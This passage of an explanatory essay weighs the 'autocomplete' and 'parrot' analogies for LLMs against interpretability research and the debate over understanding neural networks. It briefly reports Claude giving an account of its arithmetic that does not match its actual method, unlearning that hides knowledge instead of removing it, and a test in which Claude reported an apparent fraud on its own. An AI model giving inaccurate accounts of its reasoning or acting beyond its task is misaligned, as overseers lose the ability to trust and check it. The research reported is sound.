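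A supporter of the argument can reply that the relevant quantity is structure, and that noise shouldn't count. Finzi and colleagues separate the two by describing data in two parts, a program that captures its patterns and the details that the program can't predict:

total length = |*P*| + log₂ [1 / *P*(*x*)]

|*P*| is the length of the program and *P*(*x*) is the probability it gives to the data. They choose the program that makes the average total as small as possible, and require it to finish within a time limit. They call the length of that program epiplexity. For coin tosses it is tiny, because a few lines can state that every outcome is equally likely, and all the remaining length is noise.

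The researchers tested the idea on rows of 64 cells that are either on or off. At each step, a rule sets every cell according to its own state and the states of its two neighbours. They applied each of three equally short rules 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30, the result looked random and the models made no progress. Under rule 54, the models kept improving slowly, and this rule gave by far the most epiplexity.

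Qiu and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained models on 5 billion tokens of various kinds. The models absorbed little from random or endlessly repeating strings, more from images, and most from text. So there is evidence that a language model's weights contain a good deal of learned structure.

A model can learn a lot of structure and still lack a given ability. Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has extracted, regardless of whether it helps with a particular task. For example, a model could learn a great deal about chess openings and be no use for translating French.

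Learning theory even gives a reason to prefer short descriptions. For a model that has trained on *n* independent examples, one standard guarantee is:

*R* ≤ *R*₀ + √[(*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*]

*R* is the error rate on new examples, *R*₀ is the error rate on the training examples, *L* is the length of the model's description in bits, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With ten million training examples and a δ of 1%, a description of 10,000 bits guarantees that the error rate on new examples is at most 2 percentage points higher than on the training examples. With a million bits, the limit rises to 19 points, and with a hundred million bits, the formula guarantees nothing. Language models need a modified formula, but for them too, a shorter description relative to the training data is evidence that a model has found general patterns and hasn't just memorised examples.

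### The complexity may come from the data

*How a GPT Works Line by Line* explains that microgpt fixes its random seed at 42, so every run starts with the same "random" weights, makes the same "random" choices and gives the same result. The code, the seed and the file of names therefore completely describe the trained weights. The same holds in principle for any LLM, though rounding differences between thousands of processors make a large training run hard to repeat exactly. On this view, the weights add no complexity of their own, and the model's apparent complexity is that of the text.

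*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) describes a way to send the correct labels for a set of handwritten digits to someone who already has the images. The sender uses an untrained network to encode the first labels, trains it on those, uses the improved network to encode the next ones, and so on. The recipient can repeat each step and end up with the same trained network. The whole message took 4,100 bits, about 500 bytes, and the network classified 99.5% of new digits correctly.

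The objection is right that most of the complexity in a pretrained model comes from the training text. But the comparison with 200 lines of code still fails, because those lines don't contain that text. The objection gives more support to the blurry JPEG analogy, which is a claim about stored text.

For a large model, the text is also a very long description. At two bytes per token, the 15 trillion tokens in the example from Morris and colleagues would take up 30 terabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model's weights. The text alone also doesn't determine what a program learns from it, since an n-gram program would turn the same text into a table of counts.

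AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and other games, is a harder case for the objection. Finzi and colleagues point out that it used no human games. The rules of chess and the learning procedure fit in a few pages of code, so by Kolmogorov's definition its weights are almost as simple as that code. Yet the weights take up megabytes, and AlphaZero plays better than any person. The definition doesn't reflect this because it puts no limit on how long a program may run. Someone with only the code would need thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips before it played well, whereas someone with the weights could start a game at once.

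Epiplexity includes a time limit for this reason. Reinforcement learning trains LLMs on text they generated themselves, which puts them partly in AlphaZero's position. Some of what their weights contain therefore comes from long computation and was not written down anywhere in the original data.

### The version that survives

The code and the training task leave open most of what a trained model will be able to do. Training settles this, and the resulting weights contain far more learned structure than anyone could infer from the code. Comparing a model to autocomplete or a toy program is therefore poor evidence about its abilities, whether the comparison is meant to play them down or to reassure people that nothing surprising can happen. But having trillions of weights doesn't guarantee that a system is intelligent, and a model with more weights doesn't necessarily contain more learned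 structure.

This version of the objection applies only to comparisons that describe the code or the task. It doesn't apply to the blurry JPEG, which describes the weights and should be judged on how well it does so. Nor does it mean that a good description of an LLM must be long, since a higher-level description can leave out most of the detail, as an astronomer's account of the Earth's orbit does. But people can't use a short formula to predict whether a model will add five-digit numbers correctly or repair a broken video game. They have to test the model or examine its weights.

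## What have researchers found inside the weights?

Researchers who look inside trained networks call their field mechanistic interpretability. If an LLM worked like simple autocomplete on a phone keyboard, they should find something close to a list of word sequences in its weights. If it only stitched words together, as the parrot comparison suggests, they should find mechanisms that keep track only of words. Several studies have found mechanisms that fit neither description, though others give the sceptics some support.

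### Record, edit and predict

Researchers can read every weight in an open model and record its activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a particular text. But as Quanta Magazine notes, even a complete record of both isn't enough to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt. So researchers experiment on the network.

They start with many texts that differ in one respect, such as how many characters have appeared so far on the current line, and look for a pattern in the activations that tracks it. A common tool is the linear probe, a formula that estimates the quantity from the activations:

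estimate = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

The *a*s are activations, and the researchers choose the *w*s and *b* that give the best estimates on some of the texts. If the probe also works on the other texts, the information is present in the network, though the network may not use it.

To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers change it and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Suppose a line has 42 characters so far, and they want the network to behave as if it had 20. They replace the activations *a* with

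*a*′ = *a* − *μ*₄₂ + *μ*₂₀

where *μ*₄₂ is the average of the activations over many texts at character 42, and *μ*₂₀ the average at character 20. If the network relies on this pattern, a line break should become less likely. As a control, researchers can make a random change of similar size, which should have little effect.

A probe only finds what someone thought to look for, so researchers also train a second network to split the activations into many patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at once. They can then diagram which features raised or lowered the activity of others as the model made a particular prediction. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes how Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic devised a method of this kind and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

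These experiments can mislead. Quanta Magazine describes cases in which researchers had strong evidence that a model stored a concept in one place, but could change the model's output about that concept by editing somewhere else. Some models contain several groups of components that do the same job. In others, when researchers switched off one part, different parts changed their behaviour and took over its function. An experimenter who saw no change in the output might then wrongly conclude that the part did nothing.

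### How Claude predicts the end of a line

One of the most complete studies of this kind is the one that Scott Alexander cited, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. In it, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where a line of text will end. A model needs this skill because old emails, court rulings and computer code often have lines of a fixed width.

The task is harder than it looks because the model receives only token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token has. Gurnee and colleagues give an example with a limit of 50 characters per line. The last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the line has to break first. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits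 because it brings the line to only 46. To get both cases right, the model must estimate the width of earlier lines, the length of the current one and the length of a word it has not yet produced.

The researchers found ten features that track the position in the line. Each is active over a range of counts, one from about 35 to 55 and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider further along the line. They then averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150 and plotted the averages. The points formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions, or independent directions, accounted for 95% of the variation between them.

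A single dimension, with the count stored as one number, would be simpler. But the numbers for neighbouring counts would have to be far enough apart for the model to distinguish them despite noise, so the number for 150 would be very large, and transformers handle very large numbers badly. Comparing two counts would also be difficult. An attention step compares two lists by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. With one number in each list, 45 characters on a 50-character line would give 45 × 50 = 2,250, and 45 characters on a 100-character line would give 4,500. The second result is higher although that line has far more room left, so no threshold would mark the end of a line.

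At the other extreme, the model could give each of the 150 counts its own dimension. This would use space the model needs for everything else it tracks about the text. It would also make 41 as different from 42 as from 141, so a slight miscount would do as much harm as a large one.

A circle shows why a curve works better. Suppose the model places each count *c* on a circle at an angle of 2*c* degrees, and each line width *k* at 2*k* degrees. Multiplying the matching coordinates of two points on a circle of radius 1 and adding the products gives the cosine of the angle between them. If the attention step first turns the count forward by 10 degrees, the result is

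cos(2*c* + 10 − 2*k*)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* = *k* − 5, that is, when five characters are left. The maximum falls at character 45 of a 50-character line and character 95 of a 100-character line, so one fixed rotation detects the approaching end of a line of any width. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads in Claude, the parallel units of an attention step, that transform the model's curves in a very similar way.

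The circle's weakness is that a cosine changes slowly near its maximum. At character 42 of 50, the formula gives 0.995, almost the same as at character 45, although three characters can decide whether a word fits. Extra dimensions let the curve bend more sharply, which moves neighbouring counts further apart. The model also uses several heads that rotate the curve by different amounts. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the combined outputs of three heads distinguish them.

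Near the end of the network, the space left on the line and the length of the likely next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Given one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, such a boundary would rank the two correctly 91% of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues tested their account by interfering with the model. When they deleted the dimensions that carry the count, its predictions got much worse where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere. When they replaced the activations in the aluminum example with the average activations for a different count, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly.

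They also used their account to design an illusion. Files that list changes to computer code use "@@" as a marker, and the counting heads sometimes start from this marker instead of the last line break. The researchers therefore expected that inserting "@@" into the aluminum example would disrupt the count, and it did. They tried 180 pairs of characters. After most of them, a line break was still the most likely next token, and the few that caused serious disruption were mostly symbols from code. This test would be hard to devise from the model's outputs alone.

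Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles words of more than one token. The curve may vary between models. HarmlessAI repeated part of the study on open models in *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) and reported a different result. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

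The study is strong evidence against the autocomplete analogy if autocomplete means a lookup table. A table would need a separate entry for every combination of line width, position and next word, whereas Claude applies one procedure to widths from 15 to 150 characters. The study is much weaker evidence against the parrot analogy, because the number of characters on a line is part of a text's form rather than its meaning, and Bender and Koller's octopus could have learned to count them too.

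### Rhymes and sums

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had used similar methods on the same model to study how it writes verse. They gave it the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A system that considers only one word at a time would not look for a rhyme until it had written most of that line.

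When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. The earlier words in the line also changed to lead up to the new ending, which is why the researchers call this planning.

The finding shows that a system which outputs one token at a time can still prepare for later ones, contrary to a common inference from the autocomplete analogy. This planning is consistent with the model's training task, because poems often rhyme, and a predictor that has narrowed down the last word of a line will better predict the words in the middle. The planning in this example covers a single short line, far less than a person needs to plot a novel.

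The same study traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two groups of features working in parallel. One produced a rough total, somewhere near 92. The other responded only to the last digits, 6 and 9, which add up to a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer. This method needs an exact last digit, but the rough total can be off by up to four in either direction without changing the result.

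Claude had therefore neither simply looked up "36 + 59" nor used the method children learn at school. The feature for a 6 and a 9 was also active in texts that didn't look like sums, for example when the model had to work out a journal's year from its volume number, where a stored list of written sums would not help.

But when the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which is how people explain addition in the text it trained on. "Parrot" describes this explanation fairly well, but it is a poor description of the arithmetic. Because the explanation didn't match the method Claude used, researchers can't find out how a model works by asking it.

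### Many narrow rules

Other research on arithmetic makes the models look less capable. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined several open models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, and concluded that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb, rather than by memorising sums or following a general algorithm. A small share of each model's neurons did most of the arithmetic, and most of those neurons followed a narrow rule. For example, a neuron might respond only when the result lies within a certain range, or when one of the numbers has a certain last digit. Removing neurons whose rules applied to a given sum made a wrong answer more likely than removing the same number of other neurons did.

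Such rules can still give exact answers. If one rule favours every number from 90 to 99 and another favours every number that ends in 5, only 95 satisfies both. But some sums may not have enough rules to determine the answer. A pupil who has mastered carrying can add numbers of any length, given time and paper, while a collection of rules may work for most sums and fail on a few similar ones. This fits the sceptics' expectation that a model's skill will be uneven.

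It is less clear that the rules are separate. Gurnee and colleagues cite work that found numbers arranged in a helix inside LLMs, which makes it possible to add by rotation. In their own study, the ten features for line position look like ten separate rules, one for each range of counts, but plotting them shows that they lie along one curve. Gurnee and colleagues say that a description that stops at the list of features carries a "complexity tax", because it is accurate but more complicated than it needs to be.

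But the curve in Claude depends partly on a rule of thumb. The first heads to count characters multiply the number of tokens by about four, the average length of a token, and then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. A probe for the count after the first layer is typically off by about five characters, and later heads improve the estimate. So a mechanism that can handle any line width can still consist of approximations that unusual text can make less accurate.

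### Boards and street maps

Sceptics and supporters also disagree about whether a network trained only on sequences can learn to represent what the sequences describe. In an early test in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to predict legal moves, and probes could recover the position of the pieces from its activations. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different position, the predictions changed to moves that were legal in that position.

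In 2023, Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found that a simpler, linear probe worked well if it classified pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. In 2024, other researchers looked at how the network calculated its fairly accurate picture of the board and found many local rules, each covering a particular arrangement of a few squares.

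These results count against the parrot paper's claim that a model's output has no basis in any model of the world, at least as a general claim about what prediction can produce. They don't fully refute the octopus argument, because a list of Othello moves contains everything needed to work out the board, whereas messages that mention coconuts may leave out what a coconut looks like.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed in 2024 how incomplete such a picture can be. They trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in New York City, and the networks learned to produce legal turns almost every time. The researchers then tested whether the networks had a coherent map, which should allow the same continuations after two routes to the same junction and different ones after routes to different junctions. The networks often failed this test. When the researchers drew the map that best fitted a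 network's predictions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets.

Drivers who stick to the usual routes would never notice the errors. But when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. Networks trained on random journeys were more accurate on detours than those trained only on efficient routes, perhaps because random journeys include the junctions where a taxi ends up after a wrong turn.

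In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets, and it predicted their positions accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to output the force on each planet, the forces did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the best-fitting formula changed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

Most of these networks were small and trained on one kind of data, so the results don't carry over directly to a chatbot. But they undermine a common argument against the parrot comparison, which is that a system that predicts so well must understand what it is predicting. A model can score well on ordinary cases whether its internal picture is accurate, partly accurate or badly wrong. To tell which, researchers need to test it on cases where those pictures would lead to different predictions, such as a closed street.

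### Can people read single neurons?

Each of these studies covers one skill. In late 2026, researchers became more optimistic that people can understand the parts of a network in general.

Each neuron in the feed-forward step calculates one number from the current token's list of numbers, then adds a fixed pattern, multiplied by that number, to the list. In early research, many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If so, studying single neurons would be of little use, which is one reason researchers began to train second networks to extract features.

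Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence, some of which he had helped gather. He now thinks the cat and car neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

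Cammarata examined the language model Qwen3-32B and counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

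In his view, much of the apparent jumble comes from neurons that branch out as they learn. One neuron first learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs. The example is also relevant to the autocomplete comparison, because the neuron started out matching letters and ended up responding to different wordings of the same idea.

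Cammarata warns against relying too much on the 90%. The figure depends on how many weak activations researchers include and what they count as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Some people would count these as one topic and others as three.

Two later studies tested parts of the claim. One is *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026). They studied a different Qwen model, in which each token passes through only some groups of neurons, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss had been 2.0, for example, predicting the next token would have gone from being as hard as choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens to being as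 hard as choosing among 7.8.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and gave the descriptions to another model, which could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, because random text is seldom about the *Titanic*, for example. A harder test was to simulate a neuron's activations token by token. When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted the simulated values, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They found that most neurons have one dominant role, but some have several.

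*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from an Anthropic fellowship programme, focused more on what neurons add to the output than on what activates them. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in a Llama model, for example, activates in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both it raises the probability of "John". The 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, though both suggest that neurons are more orderly than researchers had thought.

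Individual facts are still spread out across neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. This differs from a table, which has one entry per fact, and from a scrambled code that nobody could read.

Readable neurons don't refute the deflationary comparisons by themselves. A neuron that raises "John" in certain contexts looks much like word association, and a supporter of the parrot comparison could reasonably cite it. The difference from word association lies in how the neurons work together. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons can be at least as sparse a set of building blocks as the features researchers extract with a second network. They used this to trace chains of neurons that together produce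 a particular behaviour.

### How much has anyone explained?

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote in response to Cammarata's essay that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested "maybe" 3%, as quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge. The two figures are at least 300 times apart. Researchers have no agreed way to measure understanding, so neither figure is a measurement.

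Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be correct. A label for a neuron gives its usual topic, but an explanation of an answer must also cover which neurons were active, how they affected each other, and why they led to that answer rather than another.

Each prediction also involves many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token if loss could rise by 2.9%, the limit from Tigges and colleagues. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token. An explanation of one prediction may therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron in it is easy to read.

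Detailed explanations also cover only selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those diagrams showed only part of what the model did. Gurnee and colleagues chose to study line breaking because models do it often and well, which makes a clean mechanism more likely. Readers who generalise from the published examples may therefore expect the rest of the network to be tidier than it is.

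Other researchers were cautious about the neuron results for similar reasons. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. In December 2025, his team had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards working on specific safety problems.

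Anthropic's team has made a similar change. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but now prioritizes work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss what led to it.

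A partial understanding can be enough for some of this work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The researchers also examined models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone who saw only such a model's answers would think it didn't know the material, even though the material was still in the weights.

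## If we know the code and the mathematics, do we understand the model?

People who estimate that researchers understand 0.01% or 3% of the best models assume that most of the work of understanding them remains to be done. In May 2026, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, three researchers from Radboud University in the Netherlands, rejected that assumption in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*. They argue that experts already understand these networks and that talk of mystery helps to sell them. Alon Zakai, a Google software engineer with a doctorate in neural computation, replied the following month on the blog kripken in *We Don't Understand Neural Networks at the Algorithmic Level*.

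### The case against mystery

The claim that Guest and colleagues oppose is common. Dario Amodei has written that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and an IBM article by a writer with no coding experience quotes this remark. Beisbart's encyclopedia entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes AI as a technology that people still struggle to understand fully.

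Guest and colleagues reply that people know the structure of these networks because they designed and built them. People also know what the networks are for and which outputs they should learn to produce from which inputs. Each unit does simple arithmetic, and Guest and colleagues ask why a person who understands one unit shouldn't understand hundreds or thousands. They don't accept unpredictability as a sign of ignorance. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, swings chaotically even though physicists know its equations. On this view, the data stored inside the model is what people don't understand.

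In their preprint's subtitle, "Mysterianism about Known Mechanism is Mysticism", Guest and colleagues call the opposing view "mysterianism", the idea that people cannot understand the human mind. The philosopher Colin McGinn, a leading supporter of that idea, complains in *Mysterianism Revisited* (2014) that the word makes its supporters sound like mystics. Guest and colleagues make that link deliberately when the subject is a machine.

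The charge of mysterianism fits a 2023 open letter about "powerful digital minds that no one – not even their creators – can understand" better than it fits another of its targets, a sentence by OpenAI researchers, who wrote only that "we do not understand how they work". The letter's signatories say that nobody can understand these systems, which does sound like mysterianism. The OpenAI researchers were describing a gap in knowledge that they were trying to fill. Gyges is closer to the letter, and predicts that some future networks will have no explanation shorter than the whole network. A person would be unable to grasp such a network because of its size, not because it was mystical.

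Guest and colleagues are right that companies can gain when their models seem mysterious. Tech Policy Press's *The Black Box Myth* similarly criticizes Anthropic's account of a test in which Claude "decided" to report an apparent fraud, since such stories can make a model seem more impressive. But companies can also gain from claiming that models are understood. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the black box problem, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the companion website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Researchers at leading labs publicly denied this. A speaker's motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

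The idea of a gap between knowing a system's mathematics and understanding the system is also older than the companies that sell chatbots. *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function*, a 1990s paper about small networks based on the control of eye movements, warned that knowing a system's function and mathematics reveals very little about what its individual cells will do.

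### The task, the method and the machine

Zakai uses the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing information-processing systems. The computational, algorithmic and implementation levels correspond roughly to a system's task, method and physical workings.

| Level | A chess program | An LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose moves that lead to a win | Predict text, then score well in later training |
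| Method | Recall stored positions, or calculate some moves ahead | Mostly unknown, apart from a few cases such as line breaks |
| Physical workings | Code running on a processor | Weights and arithmetic running on many processors |

The boundaries between Marr's levels of analysis are not sharp. Marr put the way a system represents information at the same level as its method, whereas *Lost in Translation* (2024), a comparison of language models and the brain, puts representations at the level of the task.

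In Zakai's main example, someone has bet money on beating a hand-coded chess program. The player knows that the program plays chess and has the computer that runs it, but this is little help, except that the player could pull the plug. If the program calculates only three moves ahead, a player who knew this could prepare a threat that takes four moves to appear. If the program only recalls stored positions, the player needs to make odd moves until the game reaches a position that isn't stored. The two programs do the same task on the same computer but have different weaknesses.

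The player could search the code of a hand-written program for the line that sets how many moves ahead it looks, but a network trained on chess games has no such line. Its developers provide positions and good moves, and don't specify whether the network should memorise or calculate. The choice of games doesn't determine this either. Zakai points out that a network trained on games by someone who looks two moves ahead might memorise them, and then play much worse in any other position.

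Guest's web page *Critical AI* opens with Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage had designed, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". This describes the hand-written chess program well but an LLM poorly, because developers use training when they don't know what steps to order.

People can also build a machine before they have a theory of it. In Quanta Magazine's 2019 article *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks*, the mathematician Boris Hanin compared neural networks to steam engines. Engineers designed every part of those engines and used them before physicists developed thermodynamics, which explained how they turn heat into motion. The comparison probably makes neural networks seem better understood than they are, since nobody chose their weights the way engineers chose the size of a piston.

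Guest and colleagues could answer that calculation depth is a detail, and that nobody needs every detail to understand a system. Zakai agrees with the second point, but some details matter a great deal to users. In Zakai's other example, an app counts carbohydrates for people with diabetes, and a careful user would want to know whether its figures come from a database that experts have checked.

### One unit and three units

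Guest and colleagues compare a single unit to logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no result. With two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, the formula is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)), where *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

The weighted sum *s* can be any number, and the formula turns it into a probability *p* between 0 and 1. If *s* is positive, *p* is above one half. A doctor might use the formula to estimate the risk of a disease from a patient's age and blood pressure. Units in LLMs also apply a curve to a weighted sum, though usually a different one.

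One such unit can't describe a hall light with a switch at each end, which is on when exactly one switch is up. Let *x* be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. With both switches down, the light is off and *s* equals *b*, so *b* must be negative. With one switch up, the light is on, so *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* must both be positive, and so must their sum, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*. Since *b* is negative, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* is even larger, so it is positive too. But this is the value of *s* with both switches up, when the light should be off, so no choice of weights works.

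Three units can do it. The first uses the sum 20*x*₁ + 20*x*₂ − 10 and outputs nearly 1 if at least one switch is up. The second uses 20*x*₁ + 20*x*₂ − 30 and outputs nearly 1 only if both are up. The third takes the outputs of the other two, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and uses 20*h*₁ − 20*h*₂ − 10. This sum is about 10 with one switch up, which gives a probability of 0.99995, and about −10 with both up, which gives 0.00005. The curve is essential because without it the three weighted sums would reduce to one.

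So several units together can do what no single unit can. In fairness to Guest and colleagues, anyone who understands logistic regression can follow this network completely. But that is partly because each unit came with a label, such as "at least one switch is up". The units in a trained network come without labels, so researchers have to work out what they do.

The light also counts against their statement that networks, as "turbo-charged statistical models", can provide only correlations. If people flip the switches at random, neither switch is correlated with the light. When the left switch is up, for example, the light is on half the time, because it depends on the combination of the two switches. A statistician could reasonably call this a statistical relationship, but then "statistical" covers almost anything a program might calculate. Gyges agrees that "just statistics" correctly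 describes an LLM but finds the phrase misleading, because most people think of statistics as one or two numbers.

### What a network could do and what training finds

Zakai relies on two mathematical results about what networks can do in principle. One is universal approximation, which means that a network with a single layer of units between its input and output can match any reasonable function as closely as anyone likes, given enough units and the right weights. *It used to be called big data and now it’s called deep learning* (2016), a post from the teaching group fast.ai, notes that a network with only one such layer can need exponentially more units than a deeper one.

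This result supports Zakai less than it may seem to. Twenty light switches have about a million combinations. One crude way to build the network is to give each combination that turns on the light its own unit, which makes the network a lookup table. Universal approximation concerns which output goes with each input, and a network can satisfy it without using any interesting method.

The other result, Turing completeness, does concern methods. A Turing-complete system can carry out any procedure that any computer can, given unlimited time and memory. A single pass through an LLM doesn't qualify, because it uses a fixed number of layers (93 in Kimi K3) however hard the question is. But a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, so it can keep working for as long as its context allows. Zakai notes that running a fixed model in a loop makes it Turing complete in this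 sense, although real models, like laptops, have limited memory.

A limit on context that matters in theory can have almost no effect in practice. The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives an example in his notes on LLMs, *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023). A machine tosses a coin, prints 0 for heads, and prints 1 twice for tails, so its runs of 1s always have an even length. A program with one bit of memory can keep track of whether a pair is complete. A model limited to the last 1,000 symbols can't determine this when all of them are 1s. The chance of that many 1s in a row is one in 2⁵⁰⁰, so nobody would ever see the model fail for this reason.

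A model's theoretical power may matter just as little, because neither result shows that training will find the right weights. Zakai makes this point and calls it an open question whether training searches the full range of possible methods. Small networks tend to get stuck on imperfect solutions. Large ones get stuck less often, but nobody has proved what happens as networks grow.

A model can predict accurately without revealing the law behind what it predicts. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* recalls that astronomers predicted the movements of planets for a thousand years with epicycles, or circles that move on other circles. Enough epicycles can trace almost any closed path, which makes them a kind of universal approximator, but fitting them to the planets did not produce Newton's law of gravitation. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits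 did not produce it either.

Often we also can't tell from a model's output which method it used, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out. Zakai gave Claude a scene in which a soldier shouts at a large man called Crevyzik to run. Claude summarised it correctly, although the invented name can't have been in its training text. Claude might sort words into parts of speech and treat the name like a variable in algebra, the kind of explanation Zakai finds more natural. But an induction head could also help to copy an unfamiliar name from earlier in the text. Zakai cites a study in which LLMs coped fairly well with changed names in maths problems but much less well with changed numbers, so their ability to handle such substitutions is not completely general.

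### "Just kernel smoothing"

Shalizi had been reading about neural networks and programming them since the early 1990s, but still struggled with the 2017 paper that introduced transformers. After several careful readings, Shalizi could follow the mathematics but not what "attention" was supposed to do. The answer turned out to be kernel smoothing, a statistical method from 1964. It estimates an unknown value by averaging known ones, with more weight on those from similar cases:

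estimate at *x*₀ = Σ *y*ᵢ *K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*₀) / Σ *K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*₀)

*K* measures how similar each known case *x*ᵢ is to the new one *x*₀, and *y*ᵢ is the known value. Suppose three weather stations report 10, 12 and 20 degrees, and their similarity scores to a nearby village are 6, 3 and 1. The estimate for the village is (60 + 36 + 20) / 10 = 11.6 degrees. In an attention step, the model likewise averages lists of numbers from the tokens so far, and trained weights determine which tokens count as similar.

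Shalizi contrasts two reactions to the discovery that attention is a form of kernel smoothing: "It's Just Kernel Smoothing" and "You Can Do That with Just Kernel Smoothing!?!" Both are correct. The first takes some of the mystique out of the word "attention", which Shalizi calls at best a joke. The second recognizes that many able researchers worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything like a modern LLM. They knew the formula but didn't know what a network built around it could do. Shalizi finds this humbling, and wonders what else people are missing about tools they think they understand.

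Shalizi's experience partly supports both sides. Guest and colleagues can point out that a seemingly mysterious new component was an old statistical tool, while Zakai can point out that an expert followed every equation and still didn't feel that he understood it.

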